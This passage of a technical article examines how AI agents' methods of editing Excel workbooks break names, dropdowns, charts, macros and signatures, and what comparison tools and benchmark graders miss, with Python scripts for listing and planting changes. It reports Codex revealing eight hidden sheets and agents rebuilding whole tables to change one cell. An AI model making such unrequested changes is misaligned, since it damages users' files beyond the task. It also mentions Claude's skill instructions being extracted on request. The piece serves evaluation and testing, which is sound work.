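            return [(r.get("Id"), r.get("Type").split("/")[-1],
                     posixpath.normpath(posixpath.join(
                         "/" + folder, r.get("Target"))).lstrip("/"))
                    for r in (xml(rels) if rels in files else ())]

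        def digest(part):
            return hashlib.sha256(z.read(part)).hexdigest()

        for t in xml("[Content_Types].xml"):
            if t.get("PartName") == "/xl/workbook.xml":
                out["workbook type"] = t.get("ContentType")
        if "xl/sharedStrings.xml" in files:
            shared = [text(s) for s in xml("xl/sharedStrings.xml")]
        for rid, kind, part in related("xl/workbook.xml"):
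            parts[rid] = part
            if kind == "vbaProject":
                out["project"] = digest(part)
                for _, signature, target in related(part):
                    out["signature", signature] = digest(target)
        book = xml("xl/workbook.xml")
        out["code name"] = code_name(book, "workbookPr")
        names = {n.get("name").lower(): n.text or ""
                 for n in book.iterfind(".//{*}definedName")}
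        for s in book.iterfind("{*}sheets/{*}sheet"):
            sheet, part = s.get("name"), parts[s.get(RID)]
            root, links = xml(part), related(part)
            out["code name", sheet] = code_name(root, "sheetPr")
            out["linked control parts", sheet] = sorted(
                kind for _, kind, _ in links if kind in ("control", "ctrlProp"))
            for row in root.iterfind("{*}sheetData/{*}row"):
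                rows[sheet.lower(), row.get("r")] = [plain(
                    shared[int(c.findtext("{*}v"))] if c.get("t") == "s"
                    else text(c) or c.findtext("{*}f") or c.findtext("{*}v"))
                    for c in row]
            for _, kind, target in links:
                if kind != "vmlDrawing" or target not in files:
                    continue
                for shape in xml(target).iterfind("{*}shape"):
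                    data = shape.find("{*}ClientData")
                    if data is not None and data.get("ObjectType") != "Note":
                        out["control", sheet, shape.get("id")] = [
                            data.findtext("{*}" + f)
                            for f in ("FmlaMacro", "FmlaLink", "FmlaRange")]
    for _, _, module, source in VBA_Parser(path).extract_macros():
        out["module", module] = source.replace("\r\n", "\n").strip()
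        for sheet, ref in CALL.findall(source):
            m = CELL.fullmatch(names.get(ref.lower(), f"{sheet}!{ref}"))
            same = m and m[1].lower() == sheet.lower()
            out["code reads", sheet, ref] = (
                rows.get((sheet.lower(), m[2])) if same else None)
    return out

before, after = macros("before.xlsm"), macros("after.xlsm")
for key in sorted(before.keys() | after.keys(), key=str):
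    if before.get(key) != after.get(key):
        print(key, before.get(key), "->", after.get(key))
```

For each address or name in the code, the script records the contents of the row where it starts, including any label.

Suppose the owner has signed the project, and an agent inserts the inflation rate with openpyxl and `keep_vba` on:

| Line | Original | Expected | Edited file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
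| Workbook type | macro-enabled | macro-enabled | macro-enabled | none |
| Project hash and module source | | unchanged | unchanged | none |
| Signature linked to the code | yes | yes | no | collateral change |
| Macro assigned to the button | ShowTax | ShowTax | ShowTax | none |
| Linked control parts on Orders | 1 | 1 | 0 | test the button in Excel |
| Row that the code reads as the tax rate | Tax rate, 20% | Tax rate, 20% | Discount rate, 5% | wrong cell |

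A linked signature isn't necessarily valid, but Microsoft offers a download for verifying signatures on VBA projects. A signed file can have up to three types of signature, and Microsoft's *upgrade signed office vba macro projects to v3 signature* describes a policy under which Office accepts only the newest, so each type needs its own line.

The script matches only addresses written in the same form as in ShowTax. It would miss `Cells(5, 2)`, which also means B5, and a loop over rows 2 to 13 that builds each address with `Range("C" & r)`. `Worksheets(1)` means whichever sheet comes first, so reordering the sheets can change which sheet the macro uses. Other macros take an address from a cell or from the user's selection, and those addresses can't be determined from the source before the macro runs.

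The practical test for such code is to run the macro in Excel on copies of both workbooks and compare the results. The test should run in an isolated environment, since a macro can also send email or overwrite other files.

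## How agents' editing methods differ in what they break

An agent can edit an existing workbook in three ways. It can load the file with a library and re-save it, change the XML inside the package, or control Excel while the workbook is open. The method largely determines which of the faults described so far can occur.

An agent's model doesn't determine its editing method. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* explains that Copilot, the assistant built into Excel, can use Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models, and it edits the open workbook with either. In its own apps, Claude can edit Excel files with Python instead. In October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison obtained Anthropic's instructions for doing this by asking Claude for a zip file of the folder `/mnt/skills`. Anthropic calls such a set of instructions, often accompanied by scripts, a *skill*.

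One product can also use several methods. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, Codex can work in an open workbook through an Excel add-in, but may not do so for every request. Skills and product pages therefore describe what a developer intends, but they can't confirm what an agent did to a particular file.

### Re-saving through a library

An early 2026 version of OpenAI's *Spreadsheet Skill* tells agents to use openpyxl for .xlsx edits. Anthropic's *xlsx skill* also recommends openpyxl, and its sample code for editing an existing file inserts a row, deletes a column and saves. There is no warning beside the code that these calls don't update references. The version of Anthropic's skill described here also covers .xlsm files but lacks the `keep_vba` warning found in another version. It requires agents to match a template's existing conventions exactly, but that rule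 doesn't protect slicers, because openpyxl doesn't load them.

Nous Research handles insertions more carefully in its *Xlsx Skill*, written for the agent Hermes. One of the skill's two commands for inserting rows behaves like plain openpyxl. The other, `xlsx_restructure.py`, rewrites formulas on all sheets and shifts defined names, tables, merged cells, and the ranges of validation and formatting rules. When an agent uses this script to insert the inflation rate above the discount rate, TaxRate should move to B6. The script can't move chart anchors, images or the formulas inside formatting rules, so it prints a list of what it did not shift. Nous Research doesn't state whether the script updates chart series, pivot sources or dropdown sources.

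The same skill warns that openpyxl drops all charts and advises agents to add them again after editing. That warning is out of date for the older chart types. An agent that follows the advice without checking the saved file could leave two copies of a chart on the sheet.

By June 2026, OpenAI had a different set of instructions, the *Spreadsheets skill*. It requires OpenAI's own JavaScript library, `@oai/artifact-tool`, in place of openpyxl, which it forbids unless the user explicitly asks for an alternative. The agent edits a workbook object and then exports a new .xlsx file, so this is still a re-save. The skill doesn't specify which components survive the import and export, and the new library's gaps, unlike openpyxl's, are not publicly known.

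The new instructions cover dependent objects better. If an agent adds a row to a table, it should extend a chart that plots the table, and if it adds a column, it should extend the table's conditional formatting. Before delivery, the agent must search for error values and look at rendered images of the sheets. Those checks can catch a blank chart, but they would miss a dropdown that no longer rejects wrong entries.

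It is unknown whether this library contributed to Codex revealing the eight hidden sheets, because the records for those tasks don't show which tool the agent used.

### Editing the XML directly

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, takes the opposite approach. Its skill, which MiniMax had published by March 2026, forbids agents to re-save an existing workbook with openpyxl. An edit goes as follows:

1. A script unpacks the workbook package into a folder.
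2. The agent finds the right worksheet part through the workbook part and its relationship file.
3. The agent changes the cell's XML, or runs a helper script that does.
4. Another script packs the folder into a new .xlsx file.

If an agent corrects the March amount this way, only the worksheet part for Orders changes. A slicer, a waterfall chart and a signature on the macro code stay in the package because the agent never has to read or rebuild them. The region dropdown also survives, even if its rule is in the extension list, as long as the agent leaves the rest of the worksheet part alone.

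MiniMax justifies the ban by saying that openpyxl corrupts macros, pivot tables and sparklines. The claims about macros and pivot tables are overstated for current versions, but sparklines are a good reason for the ban because they are stored in the extension list.

Direct editing can leave outdated stored results in the workbook. If the agent changes the tax rate in B5 from 20% to 25%, the cell with `=1000*TaxRate` still has 200 as its stored result, and a program that doesn't recalculate will read 200. openpyxl would have removed the stored result, so the missing value would at least be obvious. The agent can set `fullCalcOnLoad` in the workbook part to make Excel recalculate everything when it opens the file.

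Inserting a row is much harder, because the agent or its script has to make all the updates that Excel normally makes. The change notes of ExVEx, an Elixir library, list what can need updating after a row or column is inserted, including formulas, merged ranges, defined names, filters, comments and tables. For validation and conditional formatting, the library has to change both the range the rule applies to and the formulas inside the rule.

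MiniMax has a script for inserting rows, `xlsx_insert_row.py`. According to the skill, it shifts existing rows, updates SUM formulas and fixes circular references. The skill doesn't mention defined names, dropdown sources or charts. If the script doesn't update them, inserting the inflation rate produces the same wrong tax of 50 as it does with openpyxl, even though the file keeps all its parts.

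MiniMax requires the agent to find a row by its label, because a user may ask for a row after "row 5 (Office Rent)" when Office Rent is in row 4. Its final check is weak. The agent reopens the file and confirms the sheet names and a sample of the original data, which would reveal that it had delivered a new workbook instead of the edited one, but not that a defined name was stale.

Direct editing can also produce a file that Excel won't open. The release notes of *xlinject*, a Python library that writes single cells into the package, describe workbooks that openpyxl could read but Excel rejected. The fault came from writing worksheets with `xml.etree`, Python's built-in XML module, probably because it renames XML tag prefixes that some Excel attributes refer to by name. Using the module only for reading, as the comparison scripts in the earlier sections do, is harmless. It is therefore not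 enough to check that openpyxl can read the file or that the archive is valid, as the sunburst chart that an evaluator couldn't find also suggests.

*Spreadsheets*, a skill for OpenBMB's agent PilotDeck, lets the agent choose its editing method. The agent must check for charts, pivot tables, external connections and signatures before it modifies a workbook that may contain them, and it must not use the skill on macro workbooks. Checking the package first makes sense because a dashboard with slicers probably needs direct XML edits that a plain grid of numbers doesn't.

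### Recalculation as a second re-save

Because openpyxl saves formulas without their results, some agents pass the finished file through LibreOffice to calculate the results. This puts other components at risk only if the script keeps the file that LibreOffice writes.

In Anthropic's skill, the script `recalc.py` overwrites the workbook with LibreOffice's version. It starts a LibreOffice macro that computes the formulas (`calculateAll`), saves the workbook under its existing name (`store`) and closes it (`close`). The delivered file therefore lacks anything that either program can't write. Some other scripts convert the workbook in a temporary folder and copy the result over the original, which has the same effect.

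| Skill | Recalculation | Does the result replace the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | required if there are formulas | yes |
| Nous Research | optional, with LibreOffice | apparently, since the agent then reads the results from the same file |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | none; LibreOffice only makes a PDF for viewing | no |
| MiniMax | optional, with LibreOffice | not stated |

Another version of OpenAI's openpyxl instructions, also called *Spreadsheet Skill*, mentions recalculating and rendering with an internal tool, if one is available, but doesn't specify whether the tool saves the workbook.

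Whether `libreoffice_recalc.py` replaces the file matters most for MiniMax. If it does, LibreOffice could rewrite the whole package after an agent carefully edits one cell in the XML. The skill's ban on openpyxl wouldn't prevent that.

After recalculating, `recalc.py` searches all cells for error values but doesn't compare the result with the original, so it too would pass the file with TaxRate at 5%.

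The damage from a second save can depend on which files are in the agent's environment. In an old LibreOffice bug report, a validation rule took its entries from another workbook. If that workbook was missing when LibreOffice saved the file, the link was lost, and Excel removed a named range when it opened the result. The bug may no longer exist, but agents often lack linked workbooks because they have only the file the user uploaded.

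An agent can recalculate a workbook without risking damage from LibreOffice by running LibreOffice on a copy. It reads the results and checks for errors there, then delivers the version that LibreOffice never saved, with `fullCalcOnLoad` set. Nous Research provides a command for this setting. However, a previewer without a formula engine will show empty or old results until someone opens the workbook in Excel and saves it.

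### Editing inside Excel

Claude for Excel, Copilot and ChatGPT for Excel all work in an open workbook. Excel itself saves the file, so a slicer or a sunburst chart can survive even if the agent has no command for it. Excel also updates most cell references when the agent inserts a row, but not those in macro code.

The agent's own actions are a bigger risk here. Microsoft says Copilot can work with named ranges, sheet visibility, validation rules, charts, pivot tables and shapes. It could therefore unhide the Lists sheet or redefine TaxRate even when Excel works correctly.

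Using an assistant can also change a workbook's settings or add a sheet. Copilot can edit only workbooks set to automatic calculation, so the owner of a large model set to manual has to switch it first, and Excel saves the new setting with the workbook. Claude for Excel has an optional log that adds a sheet called "Claude Log", which users should remove before sending the file to a client.

Microsoft's page from spring 2026 warns that Excel saves Copilot's changes automatically and recommends working on a copy of any critical workbook. OpenAI and Anthropic give similar advice about copies for ChatGPT and Claude. Making a copy also keeps an unedited version as the baseline for a component listing. Without one, the user may have to recover that version from the version history.

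Anthropic describes an overwrite protection that warns the user before Claude replaces existing data. The description doesn't mention validation rules, names or chart settings, so the warning may not cover them.

### Creating a feature and preserving it

The documented abilities of Claude for Excel grew quickly. Anthropic's *Claude for Excel*, from October 2025, listed six limitations. A later version, *Claude in Excel*, no longer listed pivot tables among them. In February 2026, *Use Claude in Excel* announced several new tools with Claude Opus 4.6, and the June version, *Use Claude for Excel*, listed fewer limitations.

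| Listed as unsupported | October 2025 | Before the February 2026 update | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot tables | yes | no | no |
| Conditional formatting | yes | yes | no |
| Data validation | yes | yes | no |
| Data tables (which recalculate a formula for a range of inputs) | yes | yes | yes |
| Macros and VBA | yes | yes | yes |

The February update let Claude sort and filter existing pivot tables and change their fields. Claude could also edit the axes, labels and legends of existing charts, apply formatting rules and set up dropdowns. The current documentation, from December 2026, still excludes data tables and macros.

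This history covers what Claude can create or edit, so it doesn't show that Claude destroyed dropdowns in October 2025 and stopped in February. Changing an amount in Excel leaves a dropdown in place even if the add-in can't create one. The add-in can also accept .xlsm files, although it doesn't support macros, because Excel saves the code.

Anthropic separately lists what Claude preserves: formulas and dependencies, cell relationships, and existing formatting and structure. This list was the same in October and June. "Structure" could include pivot tables and validation rules, but Anthropic doesn't define it. The new abilities also bring new risks, since an agent that can change a pivot table's fields can change the wrong ones.

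The openpyxl library can create dropdowns but loses some existing ones, and it preserves most pivot tables but can't officially create them. Asking an agent to make a new dropdown therefore doesn't test whether it preserves existing ones. A test of preservation should start with a workbook that already has the component, ask for an unrelated edit, and compare the component listings from before and after.

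### Deleting a table and rebuilding it

Even in Excel, an agent can cause extensive damage by replacing a whole table to change one cell. *Anti-Patterns to Avoid*, guidance for agents that control Excel through commands, describes an agent that deletes the table, writes all the data again with one value corrected, and creates a new table with the old name. This destroys cell formatting, conditional formatting, validation rules, names that refer to the table and connections to pivot tables. The guidance gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

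Suppose the orders in the example workbook are an Excel table, with the region dropdown and the rule that highlights amounts above 150. A user asks for the March order to go from 100 to 1,000. The table compares an edit of one cell with a rebuild in which the agent deletes the old table's cells:

| | One cell changed | Table deleted and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts in C2:C13 | correct | correct |
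| Region dropdown | works | missing |
| Highlight on the March amount | appears | missing |
| Values plotted by the chart | C2:C13 | `#REF!` |
| Result of ShowTax | 420 | 420 |

Excel's updating of references causes the damage here, as it does when an agent deletes and recreates a sheet. The macro still works because Excel doesn't update the address in its code.

If the data need replacing, clearing the cells' contents is safer than deleting the cells, because the rules and references remain. A rebuild is reasonable when the user asks for different columns, but the agent should list the attached rules and names first and restore them afterwards.

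A milder version of the same mistake is to read a whole range, change one value in memory and write everything back. In the guidance's example, the range is A1:Z1000, so the agent rewrites 26,000 cells to correct one. If it writes values, it replaces every formula in the range with a constant, which looks right until an input changes.

### Methods and components

In the table, D marks documented software behaviour or published guidance, O marks damage observed in agents' output, and U marks unknowns. "Insertion" means inserting a row, and "rebuild" means deleting and recreating the cells involved. OpenAI's own library has no column because every entry would be U.

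| Component | openpyxl re-save | XML editing, as in MiniMax's skill | Editing inside Excel | Agents' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet visibility | D: kept | D: kept | D: kept unless the agent changes it | O: Codex revealed eight hidden sheets, method unknown |
| Defined names | D: mostly kept, stale after insertion | D: kept; U: after insertion | D: updated on insertion, broken by rebuild | U |
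| Ordinary validation and formatting rules | D: mostly kept, stale after insertion | D: kept; U: after insertion | D: updated on insertion, lost in rebuild | U |
| Rules in the extension list | D: lost | D: kept; U: after insertion | D: kept, lost in rebuild | U |
| Charts | D: newer types lost, others stale after insertion | D: kept; U: after insertion | D: updated on insertion, broken by rebuild | O: evaluator found no chart after an agent added a sunburst through XML |
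| Pivot tables | D: mostly kept, source stale after insertion | D: kept; U: after insertion | D: kept, connection lost in rebuild | U |
| Slicers and timelines | D: lost | D: kept | D: kept | U |
| External links | D: kept by default, some corrupted | D: kept | D: kept | U |
| Macro code | D: lost without `keep_vba`, addresses stale after insertion | D: kept, addresses stale after insertion | D: kept, addresses stale after insertion | U |

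## What comparison tools and benchmark graders check and miss

The effect of agents' edits is unknown for seven of the nine components in that table, partly because existing comparison programs and benchmark graders check only some of the components.

### Microsoft Spreadsheet Compare

Spreadsheet Compare, a Windows program that comes with some business editions of Office, displays two workbooks side by side, highlights their differences by type and lists them below. Microsoft's *Overview of Spreadsheet Compare* mentions only values, formulas and formatting. *Compare workbooks using Spreadsheet Inquire*, also from Microsoft, adds named ranges and VBA code. Neither page mentions data validation, conditional formatting, charts or pivot tables, so an empty list of differences is no evidence that the region dropdown survived an edit.

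*Comparing Spreadsheets* (Meerkerk, 2019), a master's thesis at TU Delft, tested Spreadsheet Compare and nine other tools on a sample workbook with charts, defined names and hidden sheets. Spreadsheet Compare detected changes to defined names, sheet visibility and macro code, but none of the ten tools reported changes to charts. The results don't cover validation, conditional formatting or pivot tables, and the tools may have changed since 2019. Ablebits, which makes one of the other tools, is clearer than Microsoft about its product's limits and states that the tool doesn't show differences in charts, pivot tables, images, shapes or controls.

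Spreadsheet Compare includes hidden sheets in its results, according to Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, so if an agent changes a region on the hidden Lists sheet, the tool lists that change like any other. Microsoft's page doesn't cover whether the tool reports that a hidden sheet has become visible. The tool did report this in Meerkerk's test, so it could probably have caught the eight sheets that Codex revealed.

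For macros, the user double-clicks a changed module to open a line-by-line view, with changed lines from the first workbook in red and those from the second in yellow. Microsoft's *See detailed changes between workbooks by using Spreadsheet Compare* gives the example of a function called GPA whose variables have been renamed. The view highlights those lines even though renaming variables consistently doesn't change the result. After an agent inserts the inflation rate, the ShowTax macro reads the discount rate, but the view would highlight nothing because the macro's code hasn't changed.

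The tool has three categories for defined names. Microsoft's *Office 2013 Spreadsheet Compare* explains that "SysGen" is short for "system generated", a change Excel made because of something the user did, such as deleting a row.

| Category | Who made the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names | the user | someone redefines TaxRate as Inputs B4 |
| SysGen Names | Excel | TaxRate becomes B6 after a row insertion in Excel |
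| SysGen Names Errors | Excel, with an error as the result | TaxRate becomes `#REF!` after someone deletes Inputs |

None of these clearly covers a stale name. If openpyxl inserts the row, TaxRate's address should change but doesn't, and Microsoft doesn't explain how the tool treats this. A reviewer who knows that a row was inserted above a named cell can look for the name under SysGen Names. If it isn't there, its address needs checking. The labels don't make this obvious. Kitagawa (2024) asked what they meant in *Understanding 'Sysgen Names' and 'Sysgen Names Error' in Office 2021's Spreadsheet Compare*, after online research and Microsoft's customer service had failed to help, and got no answer.

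Excel's Inquire add-in, which can start Spreadsheet Compare, also has a Workbook Analysis command that inventories a single workbook, including hidden sheets, linked workbooks and data connections. Microsoft's *Analyze a workbook with Spreadsheet Inquire* describes how to export the inventory to another workbook. Comparing inventories exported before and after an edit gives a rough check of some components that Spreadsheet Compare may not cover, though the page doesn't mention dropdowns, charts or pivot tables.

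### Why rows have to be aligned

Some checkers compare each cell with the cell at the same address in the other file. If an agent inserts a blank row above January on Orders, all twelve months move down by one row, and such a checker reports 13 differences in the month column alone, though no month has changed. Any other changes the agent made are hard to find among these differences.

When Spreadsheet Compare was introduced, Kraynak, a program manager at Microsoft, explained that it detects inserted and deleted rows and columns before it compares cells, so it can report one inserted row instead of thousands of changed cells.

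Meerkerk describes in detail how a tool can do this. The thesis presents a prototype called CompareXL, which aligns two versions of a sheet as follows:

1. It computes a hash of each cell from its formula or, if there is none, its value. It combines these into one hash for each row and one for each column.
2. It skips the identical rows at the top and bottom of the two sheets.
3. In the remaining rows, it finds the *longest common subsequence*, which is the longest series of row hashes that occurs in both versions in the same order. These rows match.
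4. If only the new version has unmatched rows, CompareXL treats them as inserted. If only the old version has them, it treats them as deleted.
5. If both versions have unmatched rows in the same place, it runs a slower algorithm, RowColAlign, on that part of the sheet to find the rows and columns that are most alike.

CompareXL does the same with columns and continues with whichever of the two match better. For the inflation rate on Inputs, the row alignment is simple:

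| Contents | Original row | New row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rate, 2% | | 4 | inserted |
| Discount rate, 5% | 4 | 5 | matched |
| Tax rate, 20% | 5 | 6 | matched |

RowColAlign comes from earlier research, where it made no errors on the hardest test sheets. SheetDiff, an older algorithm that repeatedly makes whichever single insertion or deletion helps most at that moment, had error rates of 52% to 96% on the same sheets. But RowColAlign compares every row in one sheet with every row in the other. For two sheets of 10,000 rows, that requires a table with 100 million entries, so Meerkerk uses it only on the parts that differ. If an edit inserts both a row and a column, nearly every hash changes and this shortcut no longer helps.

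### How CompareXL compares defined names

CompareXL first groups names by scope, so it compares a TaxRate on Orders only with another TaxRate on Orders. It then takes the old definition of each name, adjusts it for the inserted rows and other structural changes it has found, and compares the result with the new definition. This is nearly the same as the expected listing in the earlier sections:

| How the row was inserted | Old definition, adjusted | New definition | Reported change |
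|---|---|---|---|
| In Excel | `Inputs!$B$6` | `Inputs!$B$6` | none |
| With openpyxl | `Inputs!$B$6` | `Inputs!$B$5` | TaxRate changed |

In the second result, CompareXL reports a changed name even though the text of the definition is the same in both files. This is useful, but a reviewer who doesn't know about stale references might dismiss the report as a mistake.

CompareXL adjusts cell formulas in the same way, but to save time, the method in the thesis skips rows whose hashes match, so it can miss wrong references. If Orders contains `=1000*Inputs!B5` and openpyxl inserts a row on Inputs that moves the discount rate into B5, the formula now uses the discount rate. Its text hasn't changed, so the row's hash still matches and CompareXL never checks it.

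Formulas that refer to their own sheet are safer, because CompareXL normally hashes them with each reference written as a distance from the formula's cell. If openpyxl moves a total down a row without updating its range, the distances change and so does the hash. But Meerkerk recommends hashing ordinary addresses on sheets with more than 10,000 rows, because converting the formulas takes too long. On those sheets, the stale total would keep its hash, and CompareXL would skip it too. A checker for agents' edits should adjust and compare every formula, even in rows that look unchanged.

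CompareXL also detects when a sheet becomes hidden, very hidden, visible, protected or unprotected. It matches renamed sheets by an internal identifier that Excel stores in the worksheet part. openpyxl probably doesn't keep that identifier. If it doesn't, CompareXL would treat a sheet renamed with openpyxl as one deletion and one insertion.

The prototype detects 28 types of change. Meerkerk counted 112 kinds of edit that a user can make in Excel and deliberately left many out. None of the 28 involves validation, conditional formatting, charts, pivot tables or macros. But the adjustment step could be extended to most of these, because dropdown sources, chart series references and pivot table sources are all addresses that an insertion changes predictably.

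### What OfficeEditBench compares

Benchmark graders have an advantage over general comparison tools, since they know what the task was. For its easy tasks, OfficeEditBench gives 70 of 100 points for the requested edit and 10 each for a readable file, an intact structure and unchanged content elsewhere. Wu and Wu name these items in the structural check for spreadsheets:

- sheet visibility and order
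- frozen panes (rows or columns that stay in view while the user scrolls)
- merged ranges and tables
- the number of charts and images
- hidden rows and columns

The list doesn't include defined names, validation, conditional formatting, pivot tables, slicers, external links or protection. If the list is complete, an output can lose all of these features and still get full marks for structure. The check also counts charts without comparing their series references, so the chart that starts with a blank and leaves out December would pass.

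The benchmark's structural check doesn't appear to cover validation, so the results don't show whether dropdowns still work in the files where Codex revealed eight sheets called Lists, a name often given to sheets that supply dropdowns. Nor do they show whether dropdowns work in the files that passed, including those from WorkBuddy and Doubao. Those passes are evidence only that the listed items and the other checked content survived.

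### Requested objects and existing objects

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* grades the charts that a task requests, and the workbook time machine benchmark grades requested charts, pivot tables and formatting rules. Checks like these test whether an agent can make an object, but not whether it preserved the objects already in the workbook.

A comparison tool and a benchmark grader can give opposite results for the same file. Suppose Orders has a waterfall chart, and a user asks for a column chart next to it. An agent adds the column chart with openpyxl, which deletes the waterfall chart when it saves the file. A grader that checks only for the requested chart gives full marks. Even a grader that counts charts can miss the deletion if it uses openpyxl to count them, because it finds no charts in the original and one in the output, which matches the request.

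According to Wu and Wu, OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues (2026), first checks whether a file is usable and then applies weighted criteria, some of which deduct points for unintended damage. Wu and Wu don't list the spreadsheet components that these criteria cover. They report that Zhou and colleagues calibrated the code-based grading against experts' judgments, which has not yet been done for OfficeEditBench.

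In a weighted score, good work elsewhere can offset the deduction for a lost dropdown, but under OfficeEditBench's strict pass rule it can't make up for the loss. The strict rule is better for deciding whether a file can go to a user without review, because a high average doesn't help someone whose dropdown is gone. A score is more useful for tracking whether an agent is improving. Publishing both, as Wu and Wu do, serves both purposes, but neither result reflects damage that the grader doesn't check for.

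### Strict and tolerant comparison

The strictest way to compare two workbooks is to compare the raw XML of every part. This finds every lost part and every changed setting, but it also reports changes that don't matter. Meerkerk points out that just reordering the sheets can make `sheet1.xml` in one file correspond to a different sheet in the other.

A summary, such as a list of sheet names and a count of charts, is the most tolerant comparison. It rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses any change that leaves both the same. A component listing is between the two extremes. It records the settings that affect how the workbook behaves and ignores how the file stores them.

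| Difference between the files | Raw XML | Summary | Component listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart part has a new file name (harmless) | reported | ignored | ignored |
| Text moved from shared strings into cells (harmless) | reported | ignored | ignored |
| Series reference shortened from C2:C13 to C2:C12 | reported | missed | reported |
| Dropdown source still A2:A6 after an insertion on Lists | missed | missed | reported, if the checker works out the expected address |

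Raw comparison catches everything that changed, so it misses the stale reference in the last row.

An overly strict grader can also hide whether an edit was correct. In OfficeEditBench's easy PowerPoint tasks, if a file fails the structural check, the grader also marks the requested edit as failed because it can no longer match the objects. Doubao scored 10 points on each of 19 of the 20 PowerPoint tasks, which is what a readable file would get after failing this check. Wu and Wu warn that in such cases it is unknown whether the content was correct. Similarly, if a spreadsheet checker stopped at a renumbered chart part, the user would not know whether the chart was right.

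How strict a comparison should be depends on how the agent edited the file. If the agent changed one cell in the XML and left the rest of the package alone, every other part should be identical, apart from any setting it changed to force a recalculation. A raw comparison is then quick and reliable. After an openpyxl or LibreOffice re-save, a raw comparison produces too many false alarms to determine whether the file was damaged, and component listings work better. Comparing the kinds of parts in the two packages is still useful because it can reveal losses that the listings don't cover, such as a slicer cache that is in the original but not in the output.

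### Coverage by component

The table shows what each checker is known to detect. "Not documented" means neither Microsoft's help pages for Spreadsheet Compare nor Meerkerk's test shows whether the checker detects a change. "Not listed" means Wu and Wu don't name the component in their description of the structural check.

| Component | Spreadsheet Compare | CompareXL | OfficeEditBench's structural check |
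|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet visibility | yes, in Meerkerk's test | yes | yes |
| Sheet protection | not documented | on or off only | not listed |
| Defined names | yes; stale names not documented | yes, including stale names | not listed |
| Data validation | not documented | no | not listed |
| Conditional formatting | not documented | no | not listed |
| Charts | no, in Meerkerk's test | no | number only |
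| Pivot tables | not documented | no | not listed |
| External links | not documented | no | not listed |
| Macro code | yes, line by line | no | not listed |

All three also cover cell contents, although OfficeEditBench does so in a separate check. CompareXL ignores formula results, since one changed input can alter thousands of them. It would therefore report the stale TaxRate but not the tax that fell from 200 to 50.

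### Testing a checker with planted changes

The undocumented entries are easy to fill in by experiment. Take a version of the example workbook that has all nine components, make nine copies, and plant one known change in each. Then compare each copy with the original and count how many of the changes the checker reports. This script plants eight of them, assuming that Inputs is stored in `sheet1.xml` and Orders in `sheet2.xml`:

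```python
import zipfile

ORDERS = "xl/worksheets/sheet2.xml"
PLANTS = {
    "visibility": ("xl/workbook.xml", ' state="hidden"', ""),
    "name": ("xl/workbook.xml", ">Inputs!$B$5<", ">Inputs!$B$4<"),
    "protection": ("xl/worksheets/sheet1.xml",
                   'formatCells="0"', 'formatCells="1"'),
    "validation": (ORDERS, 'showErrorMessage="1"', 'showErrorMessage="0"'),
    "formatting": (ORDERS, "<formula>150<", "<formula>1500<"),
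    "chart": ("xl/charts/chart1.xml",
              "Orders!$C$2:$C$13", "Orders!$C$2:$C$12"),
    "pivot": ("xl/pivotCache/pivotCacheDefinition1.xml",
              'ref="A1:C13"', 'ref="A1:C12"'),
    "link": ("xl/externalLinks/_rels/externalLink2.xml.rels",
             "budget-2026.xlsx", "budget-2025.xlsx"),
}

def plant(source, target, part, old, new):
    old, new = old.encode(), new.encode()
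    with zipfile.ZipFile(source) as a, zipfile.ZipFile(target, "w") as b:
        assert old in a.read(part), (part, old)
        for item in a.infolist():
            data = a.read(item)
            if item.filename == part:
                data = data.replace(old, new)
            b.writestr(item, data)

for name, change in PLANTS.items():
    plant("example.xlsm", f"planted-{name}.xlsm", *change)
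```

The `assert` line stops the script if the text to be replaced isn't there. Without this check, the script could produce a copy identical to the original, and the checker would seem to have missed a change that was never made.

The ninth change is to the macro, whose code is compressed, so a text replacement won't work. You can instead change `B5` to `B4` in Excel's editor on a separate copy, save it, and put that copy's `vbaProject.bin` into the original package.

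None of the nine changes touches a cell's formula or stored value, so a cell comparison that reads the files as they are should find none of them. The documentation suggests these results for the other checkers, though nobody has yet run the test:

| Checker | Expected to report | Which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cell comparison | 0 of 9 | |
| OfficeEditBench's structural check | 1 of 9 | visibility |
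| CompareXL | 2 of 9 | visibility, name |
| Spreadsheet Compare | at least 3 of 9 | visibility, name, macro |
| Scripts in the earlier sections | 8 of 9 | all except conditional formatting |

The scripts miss the formatting rule because none of them reads conditional formatting. CompareXL misses the protection change because the Inputs sheet is still protected and only the permission to format cells is gone.

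Wu and Wu tested their own checks in a similar way, but the only unrelated change they describe overwrites a cell. They also tried a text string that only looked like a date and a constant in place of a required formula, and the grader rejected both. These tests show that the grader detects damaged cells, but a grader can pass every one of these tests and still miss a lost dropdown.

Two more files test cases that the nine planted changes don't cover. The first is a copy in which openpyxl has inserted a row above the tax rate, to test whether the checker can find a reference that should have changed but didn't. The second is a copy that someone has opened in Excel and saved without editing, for which the checker should report nothing. A raw XML comparison would probably find all nine planted changes but report differences in the resaved file too.
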